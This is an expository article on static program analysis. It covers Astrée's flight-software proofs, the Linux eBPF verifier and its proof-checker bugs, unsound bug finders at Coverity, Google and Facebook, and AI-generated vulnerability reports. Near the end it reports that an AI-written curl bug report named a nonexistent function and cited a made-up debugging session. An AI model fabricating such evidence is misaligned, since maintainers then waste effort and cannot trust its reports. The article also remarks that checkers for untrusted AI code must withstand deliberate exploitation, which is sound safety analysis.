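Other improvements concerned yes-or-no variables. A program may store whether X is zero in a variable B, and later divide by X only if B is false. To prove that the division is safe, the analyser must track how B and X are related. Tracking all such relations among thousands of variables would take far too long, so Astrée tracks them only within small groups. Blanchet and colleagues found that the analysis was very slow when groups had up to 36 yes-or-no variables, but fast and precise when the limit was three.

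### Counters and the clock

Many of the early false alarms concerned counters of external events. If a counter can increase on every pass of an endless loop, widening gives it the range [0, ∞], and the analyser warns of an overflow. In practice, the program counts each event at most once per clock tick, and flights have a limited length. Astrée's users therefore supply a maximum number of ticks, which bounds the counters. A typical maximum is 3,600,000, or ten hours at one tick every 10 milliseconds.

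To use this limit, Astrée adds an imaginary variable, clock, that goes up by 1 at each tick, and computes an interval for x − clock as well as for x. Suppose both variables start at 0. At each tick, clock goes up by 1 and x goes up by 0 or 1, so x − clock never increases. Its upper bound stays at 0, so widening does not change it. Therefore x ≤ clock ≤ 3,600,000. A 32-bit counter can hold numbers up to about 2.1 billion, so x cannot overflow.

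A later version of this method also covers rounding errors that build up over time. In an example from Cousot and colleagues, the inputs lie between −20 and 20, and rounding could make a stored value grow by a factor of up to about 1.00000012 per tick. Without a limit on the number of ticks, the analyser could not rule out an overflow. Over 3,600,000 ticks, these factors compound to about 1.54, so the value's magnitude stays below 30.72.

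### Filters and ellipses

Flight-control programs also contain many digital filters, which smooth a signal. Feret, in *Static Analysis of Digital Filters*, describes them as calculations in which each output depends on a fixed number of recent outputs and inputs. A common type computes

new output = a·X − b·Y + t,

where X is the last output, Y is the one before it, and t comes from the inputs. Take a = 1.5, b = 0.7 and t between −1 and 1. If all we know is that X and Y lie in [−M, M], the new output could be as large as 1.5M + 0.7M + 1 = 2.2M + 1. This is more than M, so no interval holds from one pass to the next, however large we make it. The real outputs nevertheless stay bounded.

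Astrée proves this by tracking X and Y together. Consider the quantity

q = √(X² − aXY + bY²).

When 0 < b < 1 and a² < 4b, the points (X, Y) with q below a given limit form an ellipse. Substituting the new output for X and the old X for Y shows that each step of the filter multiplies q by √b, and then the input adds at most the maximum of |t|. In the example, √b is about 0.837, so the new q is at most 0.837q + 1. If q starts below 1/(1 − 0.837), or about 6.12, it stays below that limit. Within this ellipse, X lies between about −13.8 and 13.8, so the outputs can't overflow. Astrée also adds an allowance for rounding.

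This requires some knowledge of control engineering. Cousot and colleagues doubt that a program could discover the ellipse automatically from examples in which intervals fail. They point out that giving the interval analysis the correct bounds wouldn't help either, because intervals can't prove that those bounds hold from one pass to the next.

Feret (2005) measured the effect on three programs from the same family, first with no special treatment of filters, then with a simplified treatment, and then with the full treatment, which also follows the most recent inputs exactly.

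| Lines of code | Alarms without filter analysis | With simplified version | With full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70,000 | 574 | 3 | 0 |
| 216,000 | 207 | 0 | 0 |
| 379,000 | 790 | 0 | 0 |

Astrée also ran faster with the full filter analysis than with none. On the largest program it took 10 hours 14 minutes instead of 11 hours 34 minutes, because the ranges settled after fewer passes.

### Airbus engineers use the tool

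These results came from Astrée's developers. In their paper *Astrée*, the Airbus engineers Delmas and Souyris describe running the tool themselves on a control program of about 200,000 lines. Each run took around six hours, and the first produced 467 alarms.

They traced many of these alarms to one frequently used function, on which Astrée was widening too often. The Astrée team added an option to widen less often, which left 327. Many of the rest came from a function that looks up values in a table and divides by the difference between neighbouring entries. Astrée had merged all the entries into one interval, so its computed range for the difference included 0. The engineers added two annotations that made Astrée analyse each position in the table separately, and only 11 alarms remained.

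One of the 11 alarms was real. The program checked that two inputs were each at least 25 and then divided by their sum. But the inputs could change at any moment, so both could drop to 0 between the check and the division. Delmas and Souyris eventually reduced the number of alarms to zero.

They had to investigate every alarm because an unexplained one can hide other errors. Suppose a program writes to position i of an array with four entries, i can be anything from 0 to 10, and the next line divides by x. Astrée warns about the write, then continues the analysis as if i were between 0 and 3. In a real run with a larger i, the write might overwrite x with 0 and make the division fail, but Astrée doesn't warn about the division. Its guarantee for the whole program therefore holds only once someone has fixed or ruled out every alarm.

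### What the designers gave up

Astrée avoids false alarms only on a narrow family of programs. In *Why does ASTRÉE scale up?*, Cousot, Cousot and colleagues (2009) list features that Astrée was not designed to support, including recursion (functions that call themselves), dynamic memory allocation (requesting more memory during a run), concurrency and very complicated data structures. They state that Astrée will raise false alarms on infinitely many programs. This doesn't matter to Airbus, which only needs the tool to accept its own safe programs. In gatekeeper terms, the set of programs Astrée must admit is much smaller than the set of all safe programs.

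A program without recursion or dynamic allocation uses a fixed amount of memory, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it. Astrée still needs its approximations, because 10,000 variables have too many possible states to check one by one.

The narrow focus also makes the tool expensive to develop and maintain. By 2009, a team of four or five people had spent about seven years on it. Delmas and Souyris warn that any change to the analysed program may bring back more false alarms than engineers can handle, in which case the supplier has to adapt the analyser.

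The proofs depend on information that users supply, such as the range of each sensor input and the maximum flight time. Delmas and Souyris also rewrote some assembly-language functions in C, removed others, and told Astrée to assume that sines and cosines lie between −1 and 1. If any such assumption is wrong, the program may fail despite the proof.

Absence of run-time errors is also much weaker than correctness. A flight-control program that moved the rudder left whenever the pilot steered right could pass without an alarm, because it would never divide by zero or overflow. Airbus still has to show by other means that the software flies the aircraft properly.

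### Use and qualification today

Airbus applied Astrée to the A380's flight-control software at the end of 2004, a few months before the aircraft's first flight. The German company AbsInt has sold the tool since 2009. According to AbsInt's *Fast and sound static analysis*, Astrée proved that a C version of the docking software for the Jules Verne, a European spacecraft that carried supplies to the International Space Station in 2008, had no run-time errors. Other users include Framatome, for nuclear reactor systems, and Bosch, for car steering.

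Astrée can also analyze more kinds of programs than before. AbsInt's version reports errors in concurrent code, which ANR's *INS*, a project summary from the French research funding agency, describes as a much harder problem. Since 2020, it has also accepted C++, under the same restrictions as C. AbsInt warns that heavy use of C++'s more dynamic features may lead to unsatisfactory running times and results, and recommends a simpler rule checker for less critical code.

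A sound method can still have a faulty implementation. In 2009, Astrée had about 92,000 lines of code, and a mistake in any of them might have caused it to miss an error. According to eeNews Europe's *AbsInt software qualifies safety tools*, safety standards for aircraft, cars and railways recommend tools of this kind but require users to demonstrate the tools' quality. AbsInt sells kits that automate much of this work. AbsInt also reports that in 2020, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found Astrée to be one of only two tools that met its criteria for sound analysis. Most other commercial analysers miss some errors, in many cases because their designers accepted this in exchange for fewer false alarms.

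## The eBPF verifier: a kernel that runs only programs it can prove safe

The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls memory, devices and every other program, so a mistake in it can crash the whole machine. Linux nevertheless lets users load small programs into the kernel through a framework called eBPF. Data centres use these programs to route network traffic, measure performance and enforce security rules. Before the kernel runs one, its verifier must prove that the program is safe. The verifier dates from September 2014, according to *Making Sense of State Pruning* (Linux Plumbers Conference, 2025).

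Like Astrée, the verifier uses abstract interpretation, and its developers intend it to be sound. Airbus engineers could wait six hours for Astrée to finish and then investigate its alarms, but the verifier has to finish while the program is loading, and the kernel rejects the program if there is any alarm.

### Following every path

Developers write eBPF programs in C or Rust, and a compiler turns them into bytecode, a list of simple instructions that work on eleven 64-bit registers. The verifier examines the bytecode, and if it accepts the program, the kernel translates the bytecode into machine code. eBPF Docs' *Verifier* explains that checking a program in advance avoids checks that would slow it down while it runs.

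*The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) lists the verifier's requirements. Among other things, a program must access only the memory it is allowed to use, release every resource it acquires, keep kernel addresses secret, and finish. Some rules are stricter than safety requires. For example, the verifier allows a program to hold only one lock at a time, because two programs can block each other forever if each holds a lock that the other needs. This rule also excludes harmless programs that hold two locks.

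The verifier first rejects any program with unreachable instructions. It then simulates the program from the first instruction, using ranges in place of exact values. If a test could be true or false, it follows both branches. In an example from eBPF Docs, register R3 is between 10 and 30 when the program tests whether it is greater than 20. The verifier continues with R3 between 21 and 30 on one branch and between 10 and 20 on the other.

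Twenty such tests in a row can produce 2²⁰ paths, more than a million. To avoid exploring them all, the verifier stores some of the states it has already checked. For example, it may have accepted the program from a given instruction onward for any x from 0 to 100. If it later reaches that instruction with x between 0 and 50 and everything else unchanged, it can skip the rest of that path.

### Ranges, bits and pointers

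The verifier keeps five approximations of the number in each register, which Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte (2026) describe in *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier*. Four are intervals, which treat the number as signed or unsigned and cover either all 64 bits or only the lower 32. The fifth marks each bit as 0, 1 or unknown. For example, the pattern 01x0, where x is unknown, stands for 4 or 6. If the interval is [2, 6], the verifier can use the pattern to narrow it to [4, 6].

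The bit pattern can express facts that an interval cannot. The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* gives the example of a program that reads a byte, which lies between 0 and 255, and multiplies it by 14. The result lies between 0 and 3,570, and its last bit is 0 because 14 is even. The verifier uses facts about the low bits to check that memory accesses start at suitable addresses, such as multiples of 4.

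The verifier also records whether a register contains an ordinary number or a pointer (a memory address) and, for a pointer, how much memory the program may access from there. Another example in the documentation reads bytes 12 and 13 of a network packet. The program first tests whether the packet has at least 14 bytes, and exits if not. On the remaining path, the verifier marks the first 14 bytes as accessible and accepts the read. Without the test, it would reject the program even if every packet on that network were long enough.

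### Two ways to fill a buffer

The next program stores two stack traces, which are lists of the functions currently running, in an 800-byte buffer. The kernel function `save` writes a trace at a given position and returns the number of bytes written, or a negative number if it fails.

```
n = save(buffer, at most 400 bytes)
if n < 0, stop
save(buffer + n, at most 400 bytes)
```

After the test, n lies in [0, 400]. The second trace starts at most 400 bytes into the buffer and is at most 400 bytes long, so it ends at byte 800 or earlier. These intervals are enough to prove that both writes are safe.

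This version cuts the first trace off at 400 bytes even if the second is very short. A better one lets the first trace use as much of the buffer as it needs and leaves the rest for the second:

```
n = save(buffer, at most 800 bytes)
if n < 0, stop
save(buffer + n, at most 800 − n bytes)
```

This program is also safe, because n + (800 − n) is 800 for every n, but the verifier rejects it. The intervals for n and 800 − n are both [0, 800]. Adding them gives [0, 1600], so the verifier concludes that the second write might go 800 bytes past the end of the buffer. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) explains this with a slightly longer version of the program.

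The same thing happens when an interval analyser computes x − x + 1 and can't exclude zero. The verifier links a register to its plain copies, but it doesn't record that n and 800 − n always add up to 800. By its arithmetic, a 1,600-byte buffer would be large enough, though the program would never use the second half.

### Loops and the million-instruction limit

To make sure programs finish, the verifier counts the instructions it examines along all paths and rejects the program if the count reaches one million. It goes through an ordinary loop one iteration at a time, so a loop with 20 instructions and 100 iterations adds about 2,000 to the count, or more if it contains branches. Two nested loops of 1,000 iterations each would exceed the limit. According to eBPF Docs, Linux rejected all loops before version 5.3 and limited programs to about 4,000 instructions before version 5.2.

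A program that needs a longer loop can call a kernel function that repeats a piece of code up to about 8 million times. eBPF Docs explains that this function always stops, so the verifier doesn't have to check each iteration. The programmer has to rewrite the loop to use the function.

In *SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier*, Zingerman (2026) presented an experimental way to check ordinary loops faster. If i starts at 0 and goes up by 1 until it reaches 1,000, the analysis calculates the number of iterations in advance and gives i the range [0, 999] inside the loop. The verifier then visits the loop twice instead of 1,000 times. This resembles widening in Astrée, except that the analysis calculates the bound instead of guessing it.

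Zingerman tested the method on 6,705 programs, 382 of which required the verifier to examine more than 10,000 instructions each. The number of instructions examined fell by more than half for 89 of these 382. But 38 programs that the old verifier accepted now failed, five of them because they reached the million-instruction limit. The method also has difficulty with loops that may change a second value in a way the analysis can't predict. Because i could be anywhere in its range, such a loop might seem to end after any iteration, and the verifier would have to follow a separate exit for each possible second value. Zingerman's workaround brings back the slow, iteration-by-iteration check for these loops.

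### What false rejections cost developers

The verifier's rate of false alarms depends on the programs people write, so it can't be determined from the verifier's design alone. In *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026) collected 936 reports of problems from a programming forum, GitHub and the kernel's own tests, and reproduced 235 rejections. Developer mistakes caused 191 of these. The other 44 programs (19%) had correct source code; 18 needed a fix in the compiler, 14 in the environment and 12 in the verifier.

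These figures suggest that the verifier usually finds real bugs, but they don't measure the share of false alarms in everyday work, because developers are more likely to report a puzzling rejection than an obvious mistake, and the kernel's tests are not typical programs.

Even a justified rejection can be hard to understand. The verifier's message points to the instruction where its proof failed, but the mistake may be much earlier in the program. The most common message in the sample appeared in 28 cases, which had nine different causes among them. Qwen3.6 27B, a fairly small language model, repaired 22 of 75 rejected programs when Zheng and colleagues gave it the verifier's log. It repaired 38 when they replaced the log with a diagnosis of where the proof was lost.

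For *Rex*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025) searched the histories of three large eBPF projects, Cilium, Aya and Katran, and found 72 changes that developers had made because the verifier rejected a safe program.

| Workaround | Cases |
|---|---|
| Splitting or simplifying a large program | 27 |
| Steering the compiler towards bytecode that the verifier accepts | 22 |
| Rearranging code to help the verifier | 15 |
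| Avoiding a bug in the verifier | 9 |
| Rewriting a standard function | 1 |

(The counts add up to 74, perhaps because the researchers also discuss two cases from other projects.)

BMC, another of those projects, speeds up a widely used cache by answering some requests inside the kernel. Its design needs two eBPF programs, but its developers had to split them into seven to stay within the limits in force at the time. They also had to restrict the size of the data it could handle. Passing information between the seven programs can slow the system.

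In a case from Cilium, the compiler copied a pointer with a 32-bit instruction. The verifier then treated the pointer as an ordinary number and rejected the next memory access. The developers replaced one line of C with hand-written assembly to stop the compiler from using that instruction. The program was already safe, so the change made it harder to maintain without making it safer.

### Proofs from outside the kernel

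A more precise analysis could accept more programs, but it would also make the kernel larger and program loading slower. In November, Sun (2025) sent the kernel's developers a different proposal, *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*. Under this system, BCF, software outside the kernel searches for the missing proof, and the kernel only checks it. This is a form of proof-carrying code, in which whoever supplies a program also supplies evidence that it is safe.

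When the verifier can't show that a memory access is safe, BCF pauses it and writes down what would have to be true for the access to go wrong. For the second buffer program, the condition is roughly

0 ≤ n ≤ 800 and n + (800 − n) > 800.

The kernel sends this condition to cvc5, a program that searches for solutions to logical and arithmetic conditions. If there are no solutions, cvc5 returns a proof of that. Here the proof simplifies n + (800 − n) to 800 and derives the contradiction 800 > 800. Cai and colleagues report that the actual proof has 33 steps and is 852 bytes long. Much of it concerns conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. Once the kernel has checked the proof, the verifier continues.

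Proof-finding programs like cvc5 can have more than 500,000 lines of code, while Sun's proof checker has about 5,000. The kernel doesn't have to trust cvc5, because the checker should reject a wrong proof. Finding a proof can take a very long time, but checking time grows only in proportion to the proof's length. In Sun's tests, proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the largest took up to about three seconds to check.

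With BCF, the kernel accepted 403 of 512 programs that it had previously rejected, while the other 109 still failed. Sun explained in a reply that the 512 came from 1,588 compiled files, many of them variants of the same source code, and were chosen because they required different analyses. A year later, BCF was still a set of patches that Cai and colleagues had to add to Linux 6.19 for their experiments.

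### Errors in the proof checker

Moving the search out of the kernel makes the kernel's security depend on the proof checker. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in BCF's checker when they tried to prove it correct. Some could make the kernel access memory outside the permitted area. The checker also accepted certain steps without examining them, and these made up 7.2% of the steps in a set of proofs from BCF's evaluation.

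Another bug was a rule that multiplying two numbers by the same positive number keeps them in the same order. This is true of ordinary whole numbers but false for the numbers in a computer. In signed 8-bit arithmetic, results above 127 wrap around to negative numbers, so 64 × 2 is −128, which is less than 0 × 2 although 64 is greater than 0. A single false equation can be used to "prove" anything, and the researchers showed that a forged proof could get an unsafe program past a safety check.

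A proof checked by the proof assistant Lean guarantees that Keel, the replacement checker, accepts a proof only if the condition being refuted really is impossible. On all 1,588 files, Keel and the old checker gave the same verdict, accepting 1,226 and rejecting 362, and Keel was 1.3 times as fast. The part of the verification that connects the C code to its mathematical description takes 52,398 lines. The guarantee still assumes that the verifier writes down the right condition and that the C compiler works correctly.

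### Errors in the verifier itself

Rice's theorem permits a sound checker that rejects some safe programs, but it can't establish whether a particular checker is sound. Lyu, Dwivedi and Bourgeat (2025), in *eBPF Misbehavior Detection*, note that bugs in the verifier can make it accept unsafe programs as well as reject safe ones.

Agni, a tool from 2023, aims to rule out such bugs by checking how the verifier calculates ranges. It translates the kernel's C code into logical formulas and uses a solver to look for a counterexample: input values within their ranges whose result lies outside the range the verifier computes. If the solver proves that none exists, the calculation is sound. According to Vishwanathan and colleagues, Agni has verified the arithmetic and jump operations in versions up to Linux 7.1-rc1. Agni now also runs in the automatic tests for changes to the verifier.

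During this work, researchers found that some operations were unsound on their own, although a later step corrected their results. *Fixing Latent Unsound Abstract Operators in the eBPF Verifier* (2024) describes the repairs, which are now in Linux. They make each operation sound on its own, so a future change to the later step can't expose the old errors.

Agni's proofs did not cover every possible error. Suppose the bit pattern for a register shows that the register contains exactly 15, but its interval is still [0, 15]. The program then tests whether the register is at most 10. An older version of the verifier looked only at the interval, so it followed the "yes" branch and narrowed the interval to [0, 10]. When it combined this with the bit pattern, the lower bound rose to 15, which gave the impossible interval [15, 10].

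This contradiction proves that the branch can never run, so the verifier could have skipped it. Instead, it reset the interval to cover every possible number and continued. This still satisfied Agni's condition, which requires only that no value that can occur is lost, because no values can occur on this branch. The error didn't let unsafe programs through, but it could make the verifier reject a safe program because of code that would never run.

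Problems of this type persisted for more than three years. In one incident, the kernel rejected valid programs from Cilium after a machine restarted, and an entire cluster lost its network connections. A false alarm can therefore do serious damage when other systems depend on the rejected program. Vishwanathan and colleagues developed a check that detects every such contradiction and adds an average of 1.48% to verification time. Its central operation, which they verified with Lean and a solver, is now in Linux.

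Even a correct verifier would not be enough to guarantee safety. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (2026) points out that the kernel translates the bytecode into machine code after checking it, so a translation error can change what an approved program does. Programs can also call helper functions in the kernel, whose code the verifier doesn't check. *Kernel extension verification is untenable* (2023) argues that developers increasingly use such functions to get around the verifier's limits, which also bypasses its guarantees.

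Jia and colleagues say that eBPF in practice no longer aims to serve unprivileged users, and that its safety checks are mainly meant to catch programming errors. A checker for programs from an untrusted AI would also have to withstand deliberate attempts to exploit its bugs.

The Rex system has no separate verifier. Developers write programs in a restricted form of Rust, the Rust compiler rules out many memory errors, and a timer stops any program that runs too long. This avoids the false rejections caused by the eBPF verifier's limits, but the kernel's safety then depends on the compiler and on the code that safely stops a program partway through.

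## Bug finders that accept missed errors: Coverity, Infer and Google's tools

Astrée and the eBPF verifier accept false alarms to avoid missing errors. The most widely used analysers both raise false alarms and miss errors. Rice's theorem requires giving up only one of the two guarantees, but the makers of these tools gave up both because programmers ignore a tool that wastes their time.

Coverity is a commercial analyser that began as a research project. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey, Block and colleagues, 2010) describes how it became a product. About 700 customers had licensed it by December 2009. Coverity checks rules such as "a program that acquires a lock must release it" by following paths through the code. One of its simplest checks found that the X Window System, which draws windows on Unix computers, compared a function's address with 0 instead of calling the function.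 This mistake let any local user take full control of the machine.

Bessey and colleagues write of Coverity, "We were also unsound." The tool ignores code that is hard to analyse or causes many false alarms, and sometimes skips whole files. Skipping code also saves time. Most customers ran the tool every night and wanted results within 12 hours, so it had to process at least 1,400 lines a minute.

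### The false alarms that users tolerated

Bessey and colleagues found that a false-alarm rate above 30% easily caused problems. Users began to ignore the tool and to dismiss complicated real bugs as false alarms, which lowered their trust further. Coverity aimed for a rate below 20% in its established checks, and it usually chose to raise fewer false alarms over finding more bugs.

These percentages are shares of the tool's reports, so they depend on the code as well as the tool. For example, if a program has no errors, all of the tool's reports on it are false alarms.

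Users also decide which reports count as false. One programmer insisted that the C standard allows a program to write one position past the end of an array. Another, shown a loop whose body could never run, replied that a loop always runs at least once. Coverity dropped some analyses because users found their reports too hard to understand. For years it didn't report concurrency errors, which depend on the timing of code that runs simultaneously, because these errors were harder to explain than to find.

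Missed errors caused fewer complaints because users rarely knew about them. A mistake in the early research tool made it ignore most uses of arrays for more than nine months. Users did object when an upgrade stopped reporting errors they had already seen, and sometimes when it found new ones. One company had fixed about 1,200 of 2,400 reported errors when a new version of Coverity raised the total to 3,600, which infuriated the manager. Bessey and colleagues therefore tried to keep the change in reports below 5% per release, even though this ruled out some improvements to the analysis.

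### Google's effective false positives

Google calls a warning an "effective false positive" if developers take no positive action after seeing it (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018, *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*). A correct warning therefore counts as one if a developer misunderstands and ignores it, but an incorrect warning doesn't if it prompts the developer to make the code clearer.

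For example, one check warned when a program passed too many values to a text-formatting function. About once a week, a developer complained that the warning was wrong. It was right every time, because the function accepted only the placeholder %s and the developers had used others. The complaints stopped when Google added this explanation to the message, without changing the analysis.

Google allows fewer than 10% effective false positives for warnings shown during code review, when other programmers examine a proposed change. It allows none for compiler checks, because a failed check stops the developer from building the program. Sadowski and colleagues admit that the 10% limit began as a somewhat arbitrary choice.

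Tricorder, Google's analysis platform, lets reviewers click "Please fix" or "Not useful" on each warning. In January 2018 it analysed about 50,000 changes a day and received more than 5,000 "Please fix" clicks and 250 "Not useful" clicks. If an analyser's ratio of "Not useful" to "Please fix" clicks passes 10%, the Tricorder team disables it until its author improves it. These clicks don't measure the full rate of effective false positives, since developers can ignore a warning without clicking.

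Google can set such strict limits because most of its checks are simple. One of them looks for a mistake in code that combines the two halves of a 64-bit number f:

```
f XOR (f shifted right by 32 bits)
```

If a developer later changes f to a 32-bit number, Java ignores the shift, and f XOR f is always 0, so the value of f has no effect on the result. A checker can detect this from just the type of f and the size of the shift, and Google fixed 31 cases when it introduced the check. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to such a check because the pattern is a property of the program's text. However, a pattern check finds only errors that fit its pattern.

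### The same analysis as a list and as a comment

Facebook uses its analyser Infer to find errors that involve several functions. Infer summarises each function separately, for example by recording that it may return a null pointer, which refers to no object, and uses that summary wherever another function calls it. In OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, Infer found code that would crash if a function returned null. The null value came from five calls deep, and Infer's explanation had 61 steps. When a developer changes one function, Infer can reuse most of the other summaries, so it usually finishes in about 15 minutes.

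At first, Infer analysed Facebook's Android code every night, and its team assigned 20 to 30 of the resulting issues to developers. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) reports that the developers fixed almost none of them, although the team believed fewer than 20% were false alarms. When the team made Infer post its reports as comments during code review instead, the fix rate rose to over 70%, with the same analysis and false-alarm rate.

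Developers explained that an overnight report interrupted other work and often concerned code they hadn't written. During review, they were already thinking about the code. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, since the first group was small and Infer's review comments normally cover only newly introduced problems. It still shows that a low false-alarm rate isn't enough to make people use a tool.

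| Tool | Where reports appear | False alarms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverity | Nightly run | Target below 20% | Trouble above 30% |
| Google's checks | Code review | Limit of 10%, counting ignored warnings | Analyser disabled above the limit |
| Google's checks | Compiler | None allowed | Build stops |
| Infer | Overnight list | Estimated below 20% | Almost nothing fixed |
| Infer | Code review | Same as overnight | Over 70% fixed |

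Distefano and colleagues track how often reports lead to action and how many missed bugs come to light in other ways, but they don't claim to know the true rates of false alarms and missed errors. Their security analyser, Zoncolan, follows data from untrusted sources to sensitive operations. It detected 43.3% of the severe security bugs found at Facebook, and about 80% of its reports led to action. The team knew of about 11 bugs that Zoncolan should have caught but missed. Nobody could count the bugs that Zoncolan and every other method had missed.

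The acceptable balance also depends on who reads the reports. Facebook's security engineers see all of Zoncolan's alarms, while other developers receive comments only from the more reliable checks.

### Saying what an analyser ignores

Some missed errors come from language features that analysers deliberately ignore. An example is `eval`, which runs a piece of text as code:

```
y = 2
eval(message)
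z = 10 / y
```

If the message is "y = 0", the program divides by zero. A sound analyser that couldn't determine the message would have to allow for `eval` changing any variable, so it would warn about much of the code that follows. Many analysers instead treat `eval` as doing nothing unless they can work out its text in advance. Here, they would still treat y as 2 and miss the error.

Livshits and colleagues wrote in *In Defense of Soundiness* (2015) that they knew of no realistic whole-program analyser without deliberate gaps of this kind. They call an analyser "soundy" if it covers every possible behaviour of most language features but ignores a few that experts know are hard to analyse. They mainly ask researchers to state which features an analyser ignores and to measure how much this matters.

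Even when an analysis documents the language features it ignores, its guarantee may cover little real code. A guarantee that is "sound except for `eval`" excludes most large JavaScript programs, because few of them avoid `eval` completely. An analysis that ignores reflection, which lets Java programs choose at run time which code to use, may leave out most of a large program such as the Eclipse programming environment. Astrée largely avoids the problem because flight software doesn't use the features that are hardest to analyze.

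Livshits and colleagues argue that many uses of program analysis don't need soundness. This is reasonable for a tool that helps a programmer find some of the bugs, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether to admit programs from an untrusted source, because an attacker could put the harmful code inside an `eval`.

### Proving that a bug is real

Facebook's team also wanted a guarantee against false alarms. Infer's original method tries to prove that code is safe, but *Outcome Logic* (2024) points out that a failed proof of safety is no evidence of a bug. RacerD is the part of Infer that looks for data races, which occur when two threads (parts of a program that run simultaneously) access the same memory and at least one of them writes to it. The team gave up its plan to have RacerD prove that code has no data races. Instead, in *A True Positives Theorem for a Static Race Detector*, Gorogiannis,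 Sergey and O'Hearn (2018) proposed a guarantee that, under certain assumptions, RacerD reports only real races. The assumptions are necessary because people can write artificial programs that make RacerD raise false alarms.

O'Hearn (2020), in *Incorrectness logic*, developed a general method for such guarantees. Ordinary verification uses statements of the form {P} c {Q}, which mean that if program c starts in a state described by P and finishes, its final state fits Q. O'Hearn writes [P] c [Q] for the converse, that c can reach every state described by Q from some state described by P. Q in {P} c {Q} may therefore include states that never occur, while Q in [P] c [Q] may leave out states that do occur but can't include any that don't.

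Here is an example adapted from lecture slides by Bruni and Gori (2024), in *Program analysis*:

```
x = 0
repeat any number of times: x = x + 1
if x = 242, fail
```

Ordinary verification can prove that x is at least 0 after the loop, but this neither rules out the failure nor proves that it can happen. If the loop added 2 each time and the test were for 243, x would still be at least 0, but the program could never fail.

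An incorrectness proof shows which values x can actually have. x can be 0, because the loop may repeat zero times. If x can be n, it can also be n + 1, because the loop may repeat once more. So x can be 242, and the program can fail. In the version that adds 2, the same reasoning gives only even numbers, so it cannot prove that x can be 243.

A proof of safety must cover every path through a program, whereas a proof of a bug needs only one. A bug finder based on incorrectness logic can therefore abandon paths that are too difficult to analyze. Doing so causes no false alarms, but the tool may miss bugs on those paths. According to *Outcome Logic*, the Infer team used this approach in a newer analysis called Pulse.

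Incorrectness logic can't show that an alarm is false. *Calculational Design of [In]Correctness Transformational Program Logics by Abstract Interpretation* (2023) gives the example of a factorial program that loops forever when its input is negative. An alarm about the code after the loop is false for such inputs, but proving this requires ordinary verification or an extended logic.

### AI reports before and after reproduction

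Language models also search for bugs, and they have changed both the number and quality of reports. This happened quickly at curl, an open-source project whose software transfers data over the internet. In September 2025, its founder, Stenberg (2025), wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that the project received three or four security reports a week and that only a small fraction were valid.

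Some AI-written reports were entirely false. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes one that named a nonexistent function and supported its account of a crash that didn't happen with a debugging session the model had made up. In February 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for bug reports. By October, AI-assisted reports were "typically accurate and correct", although much too wordy, according to Stenberg (2026) in *ignore the slop*. That month, curl received about 10 new reports a day for a time, and Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, counted thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for publication.

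Part of the improvement is that AI tools now build reproducers, which are inputs or small programs that trigger the failure. Maintainers can run a reproducer on an isolated machine. If curl crashes, the bug exists, even if the reproducer came from a model that is usually wrong or from a random generator. This is why violations of many safety rules are confirmable.

The maintainers do have to run the test themselves, because relying on a description of a crash, like the one in the false report, requires trusting its author. They also have to check that the test uses the real program in a supported way. If a test crashes a library by calling it with values that its documentation forbids, the crash isn't a bug in the library. Even a real bug may not be a vulnerability, meaning one that an attacker could exploit. Stenberg's slides describe AI tools as great at finding bugs but still weak at understanding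 security context.

This kind of checking can be expensive. Stenberg quotes a case from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would have cost $128,000 in labour.

Some systems therefore do most of the checking before they send a report. Microsoft's MDASH uses separate AI agents to scan code, debate each finding, validate it, remove duplicates and try to exploit the bug (InfoQ, 2026). According to Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026), several of its developers were on the team that won the AI Cyber Challenge run by DARPA, the US military research agency. MDASH found all 21 vulnerabilities planted in a test driver and raised no false alarms. It also led to 16 CVEs, which are entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. iTnews' *Microsoft's MDASH AI vulnerability scanner finds four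 critical Windows RCEs* notes that Microsoft published neither the false-alarm rate nor the number of initial findings from which the 16 came.

In a later pilot, GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects, according to Wolf and Cochran's *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026). This suggests how much filtering such a system may need.

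### Failures that rarely happen

Reproduction works less well when a failure depends on timing. Moine, Westrick and Tassarotti (2026), in *Mizzle*, give the example of a list that two threads share. To add an item, a thread reads the list, prepares a longer one, and stores it only if the shared list hasn't changed in the meantime. In the faulty version, the thread reads the list again just before this comparison and compares it with the new reading instead of the old one. The following sequence then loses an item:

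1. Threads A and B both read the empty list.
2. A stores a list that contains only item 1.
3. B reads the list again, finds that it hasn't changed since this second reading, and stores a list that contains only item 2.

On an eight-core computer, the researchers often needed more than a thousand runs to see the failure. If the failure happens once in 1,000 runs on average, a maintainer who runs the reproducer 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it and may dismiss a real bug.

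Moine and colleagues instead require the AI to prove that the bug exists. The proof, written in a form of incorrectness logic, specifies which thread acts at each step and shows that these steps lead to the failure. The proof assistant Rocq then checks the proof. An AI agent proved the existence of planted bugs for less than a dollar each on average. It also found and certified two previously unknown bugs in Saturn, a library for the programming language OCaml.

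Like a reproducer, a checked proof requires no trust in the AI, but it requires trust in the mathematical model of the language. The model used here does not cover some parts of OCaml, or errors that occur only because processors may reorder memory accesses.

### When a scanner finds nothing

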